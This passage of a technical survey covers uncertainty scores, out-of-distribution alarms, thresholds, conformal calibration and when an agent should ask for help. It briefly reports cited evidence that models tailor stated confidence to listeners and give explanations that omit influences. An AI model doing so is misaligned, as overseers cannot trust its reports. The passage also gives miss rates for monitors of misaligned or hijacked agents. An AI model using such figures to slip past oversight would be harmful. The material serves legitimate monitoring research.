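A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and softmax gives every possible next token a probability. A common uncertainty score for a whole answer is the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability of each token. This makes long answers look uncertain. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the total is about 1.1 for ten tokens and 3.2 for thirty. Averaging removes most of this effect but can hide a single doubtful token. If one of the thirty tokens has a probability of only 0.1, the average rises from 0.11 to 0.18, although that token might be part of the account number in a bank transfer.

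Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because the answer is a single letter. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 15 chat models on five datasets of such questions, with two phrasings of the instructions and 642,210 prompts in total. For each answer, they recorded the probability the model gave the letter it chose.

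The chat models were poorly calibrated. Most gave their answers probabilities above 0.95 even in groups of questions where they were right only 60% of the time. More accurate models were not better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07). Earlier work had found that models with only pretraining were well calibrated, which suggests that post-training distorts the probabilities.

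The probabilities still helped to predict which answers were correct. Plaut and colleagues explain how this is possible with a model that assigns 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. Its probabilities are miscalibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 separates the answers perfectly. In an earlier version of the study, with 14 models, Plaut and colleagues reported results for each model, including these:

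| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC of the top probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.69 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.86 |

More accurate models generally had more informative probabilities, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models, though Mixtral was an exception. The researchers also let models decline to answer, scoring 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining, and either -1 or -2 for a wrong answer. With the 2-point penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. An overconfident model's raw probabilities are too high for that rule to work, but the researchers needed just 20 labelled questions to find thresholds that improved scores substantially.

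These models date from 2023 and 2024 and range from Falcon and Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. The researchers could not test the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini because OpenAI did not provide their probabilities. The positive trend may have continued in newer models, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The experiment also tested single letters, whereas an agent's action may consist of hundreds of tokens.

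### Agreement among sampled answers

If a model gives different answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly, it is probably uncertain. Comparing the answers requires only the model's text, but the comparison has to ignore differences in wording. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy. Typically, two answers go in the same group if a second language model finds that each implies the other.

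Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France ten times. It writes "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital of France is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. The entropy over the four wordings is

−(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.85 bits

Grouping by meaning leaves nine answers for Paris and one for Lyon, so the semantic entropy is only

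−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

If the model had instead given four different dates for a battle, in the same proportions, both entropies would be 1.85 bits because each date has a different meaning. A model that gives the same wrong date ten times has a semantic entropy of zero, so the method misses consistent errors, much as an ensemble misses mistakes that all its members share.

Actions are harder to group than sentences. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries can return the same result, and that two identical requests can return different results if the database changes between them. Whether two clicks on a web page are equivalent depends on what the agent is trying to do. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since ten samples at each of 50 steps require 500 generations. An agent also cannot safely repeat a whole run that sends emails or deletes files.

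### Internal activations

A model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, can contain signs of error that do not appear in its answer. Researchers often train a small classifier, or probe, to recognise these signs. A probe adds little computation, so it can run at every step, but it requires access to the model's internals. Lin and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2026 and found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can also recognise wrong actions in a long task.

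Liu, Pourreza and colleagues adapted two OOD scores from image classification instead of training a probe. One of them measures how much the activations would have to change before the model preferred a different token. For the chosen token and one alternative, the distance is approximately

distance = difference between their logits / distance between their weight vectors

The last layer uses each token's weight vector, a list of numbers, to compute that token's logit. If two tokens' logits differ by 3 and their weight vectors are 2 apart, the distance is 1.5. If the weight vectors are 6 apart instead, the distance is 0.5, so a much smaller change would alter the choice, even though the logits are the same.

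The original method also needs the average activations over the training data, which nobody could compute for a large language model. The adapted version replaces this average with a point calculated from the model's weights, where the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible. On commonsense questions with a small Llama model, the distance score reached an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for a standard score based on token probabilities. This modest improvement shows that a score designed to find unfamiliar images can help find a language model's wrong answers, though not that it can find inputs unfamiliar to the model.

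### Stated confidence and guessing

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model and adds perhaps one line of text per step. However, Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round numbers and hedge less than people do. They also cite evidence that a model may adjust its stated confidence to what the listener seems to want, and that its explanations can leave out what influenced an answer.

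| Estimate | Access needed | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Output probabilities | Very low | Overconfidence after post-training; sensitivity to wording and length |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | One generation per extra sample | The same wrong answer every time |
| Internal activations | The model's internals | Very low | Signs of error may differ between questions and actions |
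| Stated confidence | Text only | A line of text | High confidence regardless of the outcome |

Models can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. A tester can measure this with a guessing rate, which is how often a model guesses instead of declining on the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

A low guessing rate does not guarantee few wrong answers, because the rate does not account for how many questions the model knows. A model that cannot answer 100 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 60% of them gives 60 wrong answers. Another model that cannot answer 600 correctly and guesses on 15% of them gives 90. A supervisor also needs to know whether the model would guess at the particular facts its task depends on.

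### What changes over many steps

Small risks add up over a long task, as they do in the theorems on asking for help. But the steps of a real run are rarely independent, because an agent builds on its own earlier output. For example, an agent that looks up the wrong customer in step 2 may carry out every later step correctly but on the wrong account.

Well-calibrated confidence estimates for single steps do not necessarily combine into a good estimate for the whole task. Lin and colleagues prove this with a coin-flip example. Suppose each of two steps succeeds half the time, and the agent correctly reports 50% for each. Multiplying gives 25% for the whole task, which is right only if the steps are independent. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the true chance is 50%. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the chance is zero.

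Tools add uncertainty that does not come from the model. A search may return an outdated page, and a mistyped customer number may return a perfectly valid record for someone else. An estimate based only on the model's probabilities cannot measure whether a database is up to date. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, a survey and position paper, therefore include the replies of tools and users in an agent's total uncertainty:

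U(run) = U(request) + Σ [U(action) + U(reply)]

The sum adds up the agent's uncertainty at every turn, which can be measured as entropy. A high total isn't necessarily bad. When a flight-booking agent asks which dates the traveller prefers, the sum rises because the agent can't predict the reply, but the reply makes it less likely to book the wrong flight. Oh and colleagues argue that researchers need methods that account for such drops in uncertainty during a run.

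There is also no obvious way to combine the scores of individual steps. Suppose errors are independent, and a run has 19 steps that each have a 1% chance of error and one step with a 50% chance. The average is only about 3.5%, but the chance of at least one error is 59%. The maximum would reveal the doubtful step, but it would be just 1% for a run of fifty steps that each have a 1% chance of error, even though the chance of at least one error in that run is 39%.

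Oh and colleagues tested two uncertainty scores based on token probabilities and one based on stated confidence on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They averaged each score over a run and measured how well it separated failed runs from successful ones.

| Agent and task | Negative log probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
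| GPT-4.1, telecom | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Seven of the twelve AUROCs are below 0.6, which is not much better than guessing. Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on about 97% of the telecom tasks, so its results there depend on very few failures. Averaging may also have hidden some doubtful steps, so combining the same signals differently could still give better results.

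### Confidence during a run

An agent's confidence is most useful while someone can still act on it. Lin and colleagues propose a protocol for testing it at that point:

1. After every step, ask the agent for the probability that the whole run will succeed.
2. When the run ends, compare all of these forecasts with the outcome.
3. Report the gap between forecast and success rate separately for early and late steps.
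4. Compare the forecasts with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far.

Reporting forecast errors separately for early and late steps matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If an agent's forecasts are 20 points too low early in its runs and 20 points too high later, its overall average may look right. Comparing the forecasts with a step-count baseline also matters, because failing runs often last longer and the number of steps alone can therefore predict failure. This baseline can use only the steps taken so far, since the run's final length is unknown while the agent is still working.

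The researchers applied the protocol to HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching for articles, and to ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. HotpotQA runs had a limit of six steps and ALFWorld runs had a limit of fifty. In the table, a positive gap means the agent was overconfident.

| Agent and task | Success rate | Early gap, in points | Late gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
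| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were much too confident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. On HotpotQA, Gemini was both more accurate and more overconfident than the other model.

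On ALFWorld, the number of steps predicted success far better than the agent's own forecasts did. For Qwen, the step count had an AUROC of 0.76 and the forecasts had 0.53. For Llama, the step count had 0.77 and the forecasts had 0.29, so Llama tended to be more confident in the runs that failed. On HotpotQA, Qwen's forecasts and the step count performed too similarly to tell reliably which was better. Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step count did, but they were much less well calibrated. A developer would therefore have to test an agent's stated confidence on the task it will perform before relying on it.

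Correcting forecasts afterwards can give a false impression of success. When the researchers adjusted Llama's forecasts to match observed success rates, the calibration error fell almost to zero because nearly every step received the same forecast, about 11%. Such uniform forecasts are useless for deciding which run needs help.

ALFWorld also includes a planner that calculates how many steps remain, so the researchers could identify the first step that took each agent further from its goal. On average, this mistake came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama. Both agents reported about 85% confidence in that action, so an alarm triggered by low confidence would often have missed it. In roughly 60% of the affected runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, yet only about 10% of Qwen's affected runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded.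 The researchers attribute the low success rates to the steps the agents used up in recovering.

### Telling an agent to quit

An agent might act on its doubts without reporting a number. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving language-model agents permission to abandon a task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to grant delivery access to Alice Smith. If it is unclear which Alice Smith the user means, the agent could let the wrong person into a house, so it should stop and explain the problem.

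The researchers tested 12 models on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The users' requests are harmless but leave out important details, and the simulator is designed to create situations in which an agent is likely to make a mistake. Another language model rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

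Each model attempted the tasks with the standard instructions alone and with each of two added prompts. The simple prompt only gave the agent permission to quit. The detailed prompt required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. On average, the simple prompt raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01, while the detailed prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The researchers attribute the weaker effect of permission alone to a "compulsion to act".

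The averages conceal large differences between models. These are some of the results for the detailed prompt:

| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

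Claude 4 Sonnet quit almost three quarters of the tasks with hardly any loss of helpfulness. The researchers infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly, which is plausible because Claude's helpfulness was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. But the benchmark consists of risky tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work. The prompt did not protect Llama 3.1 8B, which never quit.

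Plaut, who worked on the study, acknowledges that it did not test a prompt that asked for safe behaviour without mentioning quitting. Such a prompt might have produced much of the same gain, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. He also notes that the results come from a single benchmark. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. Still, the change is easy to try and requires no access to a model's probabilities or internals.

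### Why a good estimate may not improve the outcome

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of failure would not settle whether to interrupt an agent. The benefit of helping is the difference between two expected results:

benefit = E[result with help] − E[result without help]

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. Two runs each have a 60% chance of failing. In the first, advice would cut that chance to 20%, for a benefit of 0.4. In the second, the agent has already emailed a confidential file to the wrong person, and advice would change nothing, so the benefit is zero. A third run has only a 10% chance of failing, but an interruption would confuse the agent and raise that chance to 25%, for a benefit of −0.15. An alarm based on risk would treat the first two runs the same. In the rule p × H > c, uncertainty helps to estimate p but is of little use for estimating H, the harm that asking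 would avoid.

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured these benefits directly. They recorded 1,864 runs by two agents, based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld, an online shopping simulation and AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. They then restarted the runs from every step except the last, each time giving the agent one of four kinds of help and letting it continue to the end. The help was an instruction to reflect, feedback from a critic, an action chosen by a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

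On AppWorld, a classifier that combined 14 uncertainty scores separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the scores were poor at showing where in a failed run help would work. Even the best one, the probability the model gave to the word "True" when shown its own output, had a median rank correlation within failed runs of only 0.15 with the benefit of advice based on past failures. This score was among the worst at detecting failed Gemma runs, so a developer who chose a score because it predicted failure could easily choose the wrong one for timing help.

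The right moment to help also depended on the kind of help. When the researchers ranked the steps of a run by how much each kind of help achieved, the rankings correlated only weakly with one another (0.02 to 0.19). Often, a stronger model could not rescue the run at a step where a critic could. Help given at a random step of a successful run lowered the score on average, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1.

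These results led Li and colleagues to train a monitor on the measured benefits of help instead of on failure. The monitor, VoS, uses all 14 scores to estimate the benefit of help at each step, and it limits how many successful runs it disturbs. It improved results in all 12 combinations of task, agent and timing, by 7.8 percentage points on average, and beat the best of five earlier methods in 11 of them. The gains varied widely. When VoS could review a finished run and go back to an earlier step, Qwen's success rate rose from 52.5% to 78.4% on ALFWorld but only from 65.5% to 66.5% on AppWorld.

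The study did not test stated confidence or agreement among samples, which might better identify when help would be useful. All the help came from language models. A human supervisor may know something the models do not, such as which Alice Smith the user meant, so asking one could be worthwhile even at a step where none of the four kinds of help worked. To train a similar monitor for human help, a developer would need records of how people's answers affected the agent's runs, including runs that were already going well.

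## Choosing when the alarm goes off

The scores described so far rank situations, but a supervisor also needs a way to decide which ones deserve a warning. If a score were the probability that an input is OOD, the supervisor could choose a cut-off directly, for example by asking to see every input with at least a 20% chance of being OOD. But an energy of −2 or a Mahalanobis distance of 10 is not a probability, and a softmax probability is the chance of a class or an action, not the chance that the input is OOD.

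### Why a score is not a chance

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an input x is OOD:

P(OOD | x) = α p_out(x) / [α p_out(x) + (1 − α) p_in(x)]

The base rate α is the share of all inputs in operation that are OOD. The densities p_in(x) and p_out(x) measure how common x is among familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose x is ten times as common among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones. The chance that x is OOD is then about 53% if 10% of all inputs are OOD, but about 5% if only 0.5% are.

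Training data can be used to estimate p_in, but not the other two quantities. Example outliers cannot reliably be used to estimate them either, because they may not resemble what the system will meet in operation, as Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues point out in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022).

Changing the base rate changes every input's probability of being OOD but not the ranking of the inputs, so researchers can compute an AUROC without knowing the base rate. The ranking does depend on p_out. A score that uses only p_in, such as −log p(x), ranks inputs as Bayes' rule would if OOD inputs were spread evenly over all possible inputs. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that no score can have a higher AUROC when they are spread this way. Bitterwolf and colleagues use the same fact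 to explain why density scores work badly on images. Images drawn evenly from all possible pixel values look like static, and a score suited to separating photographs from static may be little help in detecting photographs of unfamiliar things.

### Thresholds from familiar inputs

Developers usually avoid the problem by choosing a false-alarm rate instead, which requires only familiar data. They keep some familiar inputs out of training, score them, and set the threshold at a percentile of those scores. For example, if they sort 1,000 scores in ascending order and set the threshold at the 950th, about 5% of familiar inputs should exceed it. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) follows the common convention of accepting 95% of familiar inputs. UBOOD's rule of the mean plus one standard deviation is a looser version of the same idea.

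*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) explains that familiar data is enough to set a tolerable false-alarm rate, but balancing false alarms against misses also requires examples of OOD inputs. Those examples may become available only once the agent is in operation. *ASAT* (2025) uses people's labels for such inputs to update both the score and the threshold, aiming to limit the share of OOD inputs that are classified as familiar.

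The held-out data must also match the familiar inputs the agent will meet. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), detectors calibrated on training data raised false alarms at 1.94 times the intended rate, because even the familiar test data differed somewhat from the training data.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested a monitor that combined Mahalanobis distance with a guard model, which screens for misaligned behaviour. The monitor caught 56% of misaligned cases at a 2% false-alarm rate, 43% at 1% and 35% at 0.5%.

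A strict threshold can also delay the alarm. In the LunarLander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score on held-out familiar transitions, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile. A maximum is a fragile threshold because it depends on a single extreme example. PEDM had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors but was the slowest to raise an alarm, taking 272 steps on average, where 334 meant no alarm before the episode ended. When the fault exaggerated every movement of the lander, the time-series detector had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM (0.899 versus 0.927) but raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297.

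### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Most warnings can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 episodes, of which 50 are OOD, and each episode gets one score. The table compares two thresholds.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 45 | about 498 | 8% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 30 | about 10 | 75% |

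The first threshold catches 15 more OOD episodes, but the supervisor has to check about 500 more warnings, or roughly 34 for each extra detection. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a detection prevents and how much effort a check takes, as in the rule for deciding when to ask.

A test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar episodes would hide the problem, because 95% of the warnings at the first threshold would then be true. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a real case of this error. A detector's warnings were right 100% and 91% of the time on two datasets that consisted mostly or entirely of the kind of example it was looking for. Averaging these figures would suggest about 95% on a third dataset, where only 10.5% of examples were of that kind. The actual figure was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule predicted.

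When attacks are rare, most alerts about language-model agents can also be false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that look for agents under an attacker's control. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but with a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs contained an attack. If only 0.1% of runs contained an attack, about one alert in 250 would be true. Several of the detectors also flagged some kinds of harmless run more often than others, so the false-alarm rate can change with the agent's ordinary work.

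Computer security has long had this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. A detector that caught all 20 would have to flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be true.

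### False alarms over many steps

Many monitors score every step of an episode, which gives them many chances to raise a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, and assuming that steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a familiar episode of 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

To keep this chance at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.026%, or 1 in 3,900.

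Scores at neighbouring steps usually rise and fall together, so the independence assumption is often wrong. If false alarms always came in runs of ten, a 1% rate per step would mean an average of one run every five episodes, and about 18% of episodes would contain a false alarm.

A developer can avoid the assumption by calibrating on whole episodes: record the highest score in each familiar episode, then set the threshold at a percentile of these maxima. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses the 97th percentile, so about 3% of familiar episodes should raise an alarm. However, each episode provides only one calibration score, and the threshold is too low for episodes longer than those in the calibration data.

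### Conformal calibration

A percentile from a limited sample is only an estimate. Conformal calibration adjusts for the size of the sample and gives a guarantee. In the version studied by Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, it works as follows:

1. Train the detector on some familiar inputs and score n others, called the calibration set.
2. Score the new input and count how many calibration inputs score at least as high. Call this number k.
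3. Compute the p-value, p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).
4. Warn the supervisor if p is no higher than the chosen false-alarm rate.

If the new input comes from the same source as the n calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 999 calibration inputs and a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector warns when at most nine of them score as high as the new input. A familiar input has exactly a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten of the 1,000 scores. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 0.1% false-alarm rate requires at least 999 calibration inputs.

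The guarantee covers only false alarms. It holds for any score, even a random number, which would trigger warnings for 1% of familiar inputs and 1% of unfamiliar ones. A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of familiar inputs would look at least this unusual. It is not the chance that the input is familiar, which requires Bayes' rule to calculate.

Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration inputs and a 1% target, the actual false-alarm rate typically differs from the target by about 0.3 percentage points, and a developer with an unlucky set has that error until the threshold is changed. Bates and colleagues therefore offer more cautious p-values, which are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 99%.

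They also prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method, can directly limit the share of warnings that are false if a supervisor reviews inputs in batches. The procedure sorts the m p-values in a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. On average, no more than a share q of the flagged inputs are familiar. With q at 25%, flagging 30 of 10,000 episodes requires the 30th smallest p-value to be at most 0.00075. The procedure needs no base rate, because the batch shows how many inputs look unusual. But it has to wait for the whole batch, so it is better suited to later review than to stopping an agent in time.

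All of these guarantees assume that familiar inputs in operation come from the same source as the calibration set. An OOD input violates this assumption, and the detector should give it a low p-value, though it isn't guaranteed to. A harmless change, such as a change of season, also violates the assumption, so if a developer calibrates a delivery robot's detector in summer, the guarantees no longer limit false alarms in winter.

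### KnowNo

A shift does more damage when the guarantee is about the agent's success. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. For example, a user might say "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The model lists four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.

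For calibration, the researchers labelled the correct option in 400 scenarios. A scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method uses the 341st lowest score as its cutoff, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. Suppose that score is 0.9. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.1. If the plastic bowl gets 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, it keeps both and asks the user to choose. If they get 0.95 and 0.03, it goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

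In at least 85% of new scenarios, the options kept include the correct one, so a robot with a reliable helper chooses correctly at least that often. The researchers used a slightly stricter threshold to allow for an unlucky calibration set. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on whole sequences, using the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step.

In 50 trials of sorting toy food with a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks and asked for help on 58% of steps. A method that used the language model's raw probabilities completed 72% and asked on 72% of steps. Without help, the robot completed only 38%. In a separate planning test, the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E. Calibration compensated for the worse model by making KnowNo ask for help more often, in 86% of scenarios instead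 of 67%, and it still met its 85% target.

The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the 400 in the calibration set. In a kitchen with unfamiliar appliances, the model might give a wrong option a probability of 0.95, and the robot would act without asking. The guarantee also assumes that the text describes the relevant objects, that the robot can carry out its plan, and that the person helps faithfully. In a real kitchen test, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%.

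### A claimed detection guarantee for reinforcement learning

Prashant and colleagues use conformal calibration to set the threshold for their detector of unfamiliar transitions. They run the trained agent in its training environment, then pool and sort the reconstruction errors of five autoencoders. A tolerance δ determines which of these errors becomes the threshold. In operation, the detector flags a transition only if all five of its errors reach the threshold. They state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

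Familiar data alone cannot support that claim. When δ is 5%, the algorithm sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of familiar errors, so a single autoencoder would flag about 95% of familiar transitions. It would also detect at least 95% of unfamiliar transitions if their errors were generally at least as large as familiar ones, but this is an assumption about unfamiliar inputs. Requiring all five errors to reach the threshold reduces false alarms but can also reduce detections.

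Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate comes with a high false-alarm rate. Their overall AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 on four simulated tasks show that the errors contain useful information. A developer could instead guarantee few false alarms by setting the threshold for the same errors near the top of the range seen on familiar inputs.

### Learning of a lasting mismatch from the rate of warnings

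One warning may be chance, but the rate of warnings can show that conditions have changed. Suppose an agent processes 10,000 inputs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If all of them are familiar and independent, the supervisor should expect 100 warnings, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

A count of 160 is six standard deviations above the expected count, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million such periods. The supervisor can conclude that something has changed without knowing which of the 160 warnings are false. A count of 40 would also suggest a change, because some detectors score unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than the training data, as density models did with images of house numbers.

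The conclusion is weaker if the warnings are not independent. If they come in runs of ten, the standard deviation is about 32, and 160 is less than two standard deviations above the average. An error in the threshold also weakens the conclusion. With only 999 calibration inputs, the false-alarm rate is uncertain by 0.3 percentage points, or about 31 warnings. Reducing this uncertainty to three warnings would take around 100,000 calibration inputs.

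Waiting for 10,000 inputs may also take too long. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reviews tests that update after every observation. These tests measure evidence by the log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when an observation is more probable after the change than before it.

| Test | What it compares with a threshold | Main property |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart | Evidence from the latest observation or batch | Best chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs, but ignores earlier evidence |
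| CUSUM | Total evidence since the most likely time of the change | Shortest worst-case delay for a given false-alarm rate, if both distributions are known |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | Combined evidence for every possible time of the change | Close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are rare |

In one example, the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 steps later. With a threshold of 1, it would react sooner, but it raises a false alarm at step 112, well before the change.

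When false alarms are rare, the average delay of CUSUM is roughly

delay ≈ ln(average number of steps between false alarms) / D

where D measures how much the distributions before and after the change differ. For this small rise, D is 0.005, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 460 steps to the delay. For a rise of one full standard deviation, D is 0.5 and the added delay is only about five steps. Supervisors can therefore have rare false alarms and quick detection of large changes, but not of small ones.

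These tests control the average time between false alarms, so a false alarm will eventually occur. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) presents a test that instead limits the chance of ever having one. The test works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that new scores will be systematically higher or lower than those in a fixed reference set. If nothing has changed, no bet is favourable, so a monitor that waits for 100 units before it warns the supervisor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, provided the reference set is not unusually misleading. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes ready-made software for tests of this kind.

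An earlier betting test lost money during long quiet periods and had to win it back after a shift, so its median detection delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 familiar inputs. The new test divides the starting money among many gamblers who begin betting at different times, so some still have their full stake when the shift comes. After 4,000 to 8,000 familiar inputs, it detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier betting tests. Liu and colleagues also prove that, with a permanent limit on false alarms, the delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the quiet period.

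The limit relies on the scores for familiar inputs being independent, but scores from steps in the same episode rarely are. A developer could instead give the test one score per episode, such as the highest, but the supervisor would then learn of a shift only after several episodes.

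## Testing whether the alarm catches the failures that matter

After choosing a score and a threshold, a developer still has to test whether the warnings prevent failures. A high AUROC on a standard benchmark is only weak evidence of this. Suppose a fault begins at step 51 of a 100-step episode, the robot drops its load at step 60, and the detector's score rises only at step 66. The last 35 steps then score higher than any familiar step, while the 15 faulty steps before them score about the same as familiar ones. The AUROC is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85, even though the warning came six steps after the robot dropped the load.

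Benchmarks also usually label inputs by their source, regardless of how the agent handled them, so a detector gets full credit for flagging a change that didn't affect the agent's work. The changes are often large, and a detector that can tell house numbers from animals may still miss a smaller change, such as a coin in a new place.

A better test measures how much the warnings improve the agent's performance. The tester lets the agent ask for help, records how well it performs, and repeats the test with thresholds that make it ask more or less often. The tester then compares the performance at each rate of asking with that of an agent that asks equally often but at random, because a competent supervisor's help tends to improve results even when the agent asks at poorly chosen times.

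### Random asking as the baseline

Suppose an agent earns 6 points on average in changed conditions and its supervisor would earn 9. If the agent hands over a random share p of its episodes from the start, the average is

(1 − p) × 6 + p × 9

With p at 20%, handing over episodes at random gains 6.6 points. A detector that hands over the same share of episodes and gains 6.5 points does better than an agent working without help, but worse than random selection. If the agent asks for help with single steps instead of whole episodes, the random baseline may not be a straight line, so the tester has to measure it.

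A tester can also compare agents that ask for help at different rates by deducting points for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a fixed penalty for each step on which the supervisor is in control. The penalty is α × R̄, where R̄ is the supervisor's average reward per step and α is a number from 0 to 1. If the supervisor earns 10 points in 100 steps, R̄ is 0.1. With α at 0.5, the penalty for 30 steps of help is 1.5 points, so an agent that earns 9 points with that help scores 7.5. With α at 1, an agent that leaves every step to the supervisor scores about zero. Users value their time differently, so the paper combines the results for six values of α into one score.

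Researchers compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help across 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and robot-arm tasks. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy they trained directly on the test conditions with the supervisor present. They used this policy as a yardstick instead of human judgement because people find it hard to tell exactly when an AI agent needs help.

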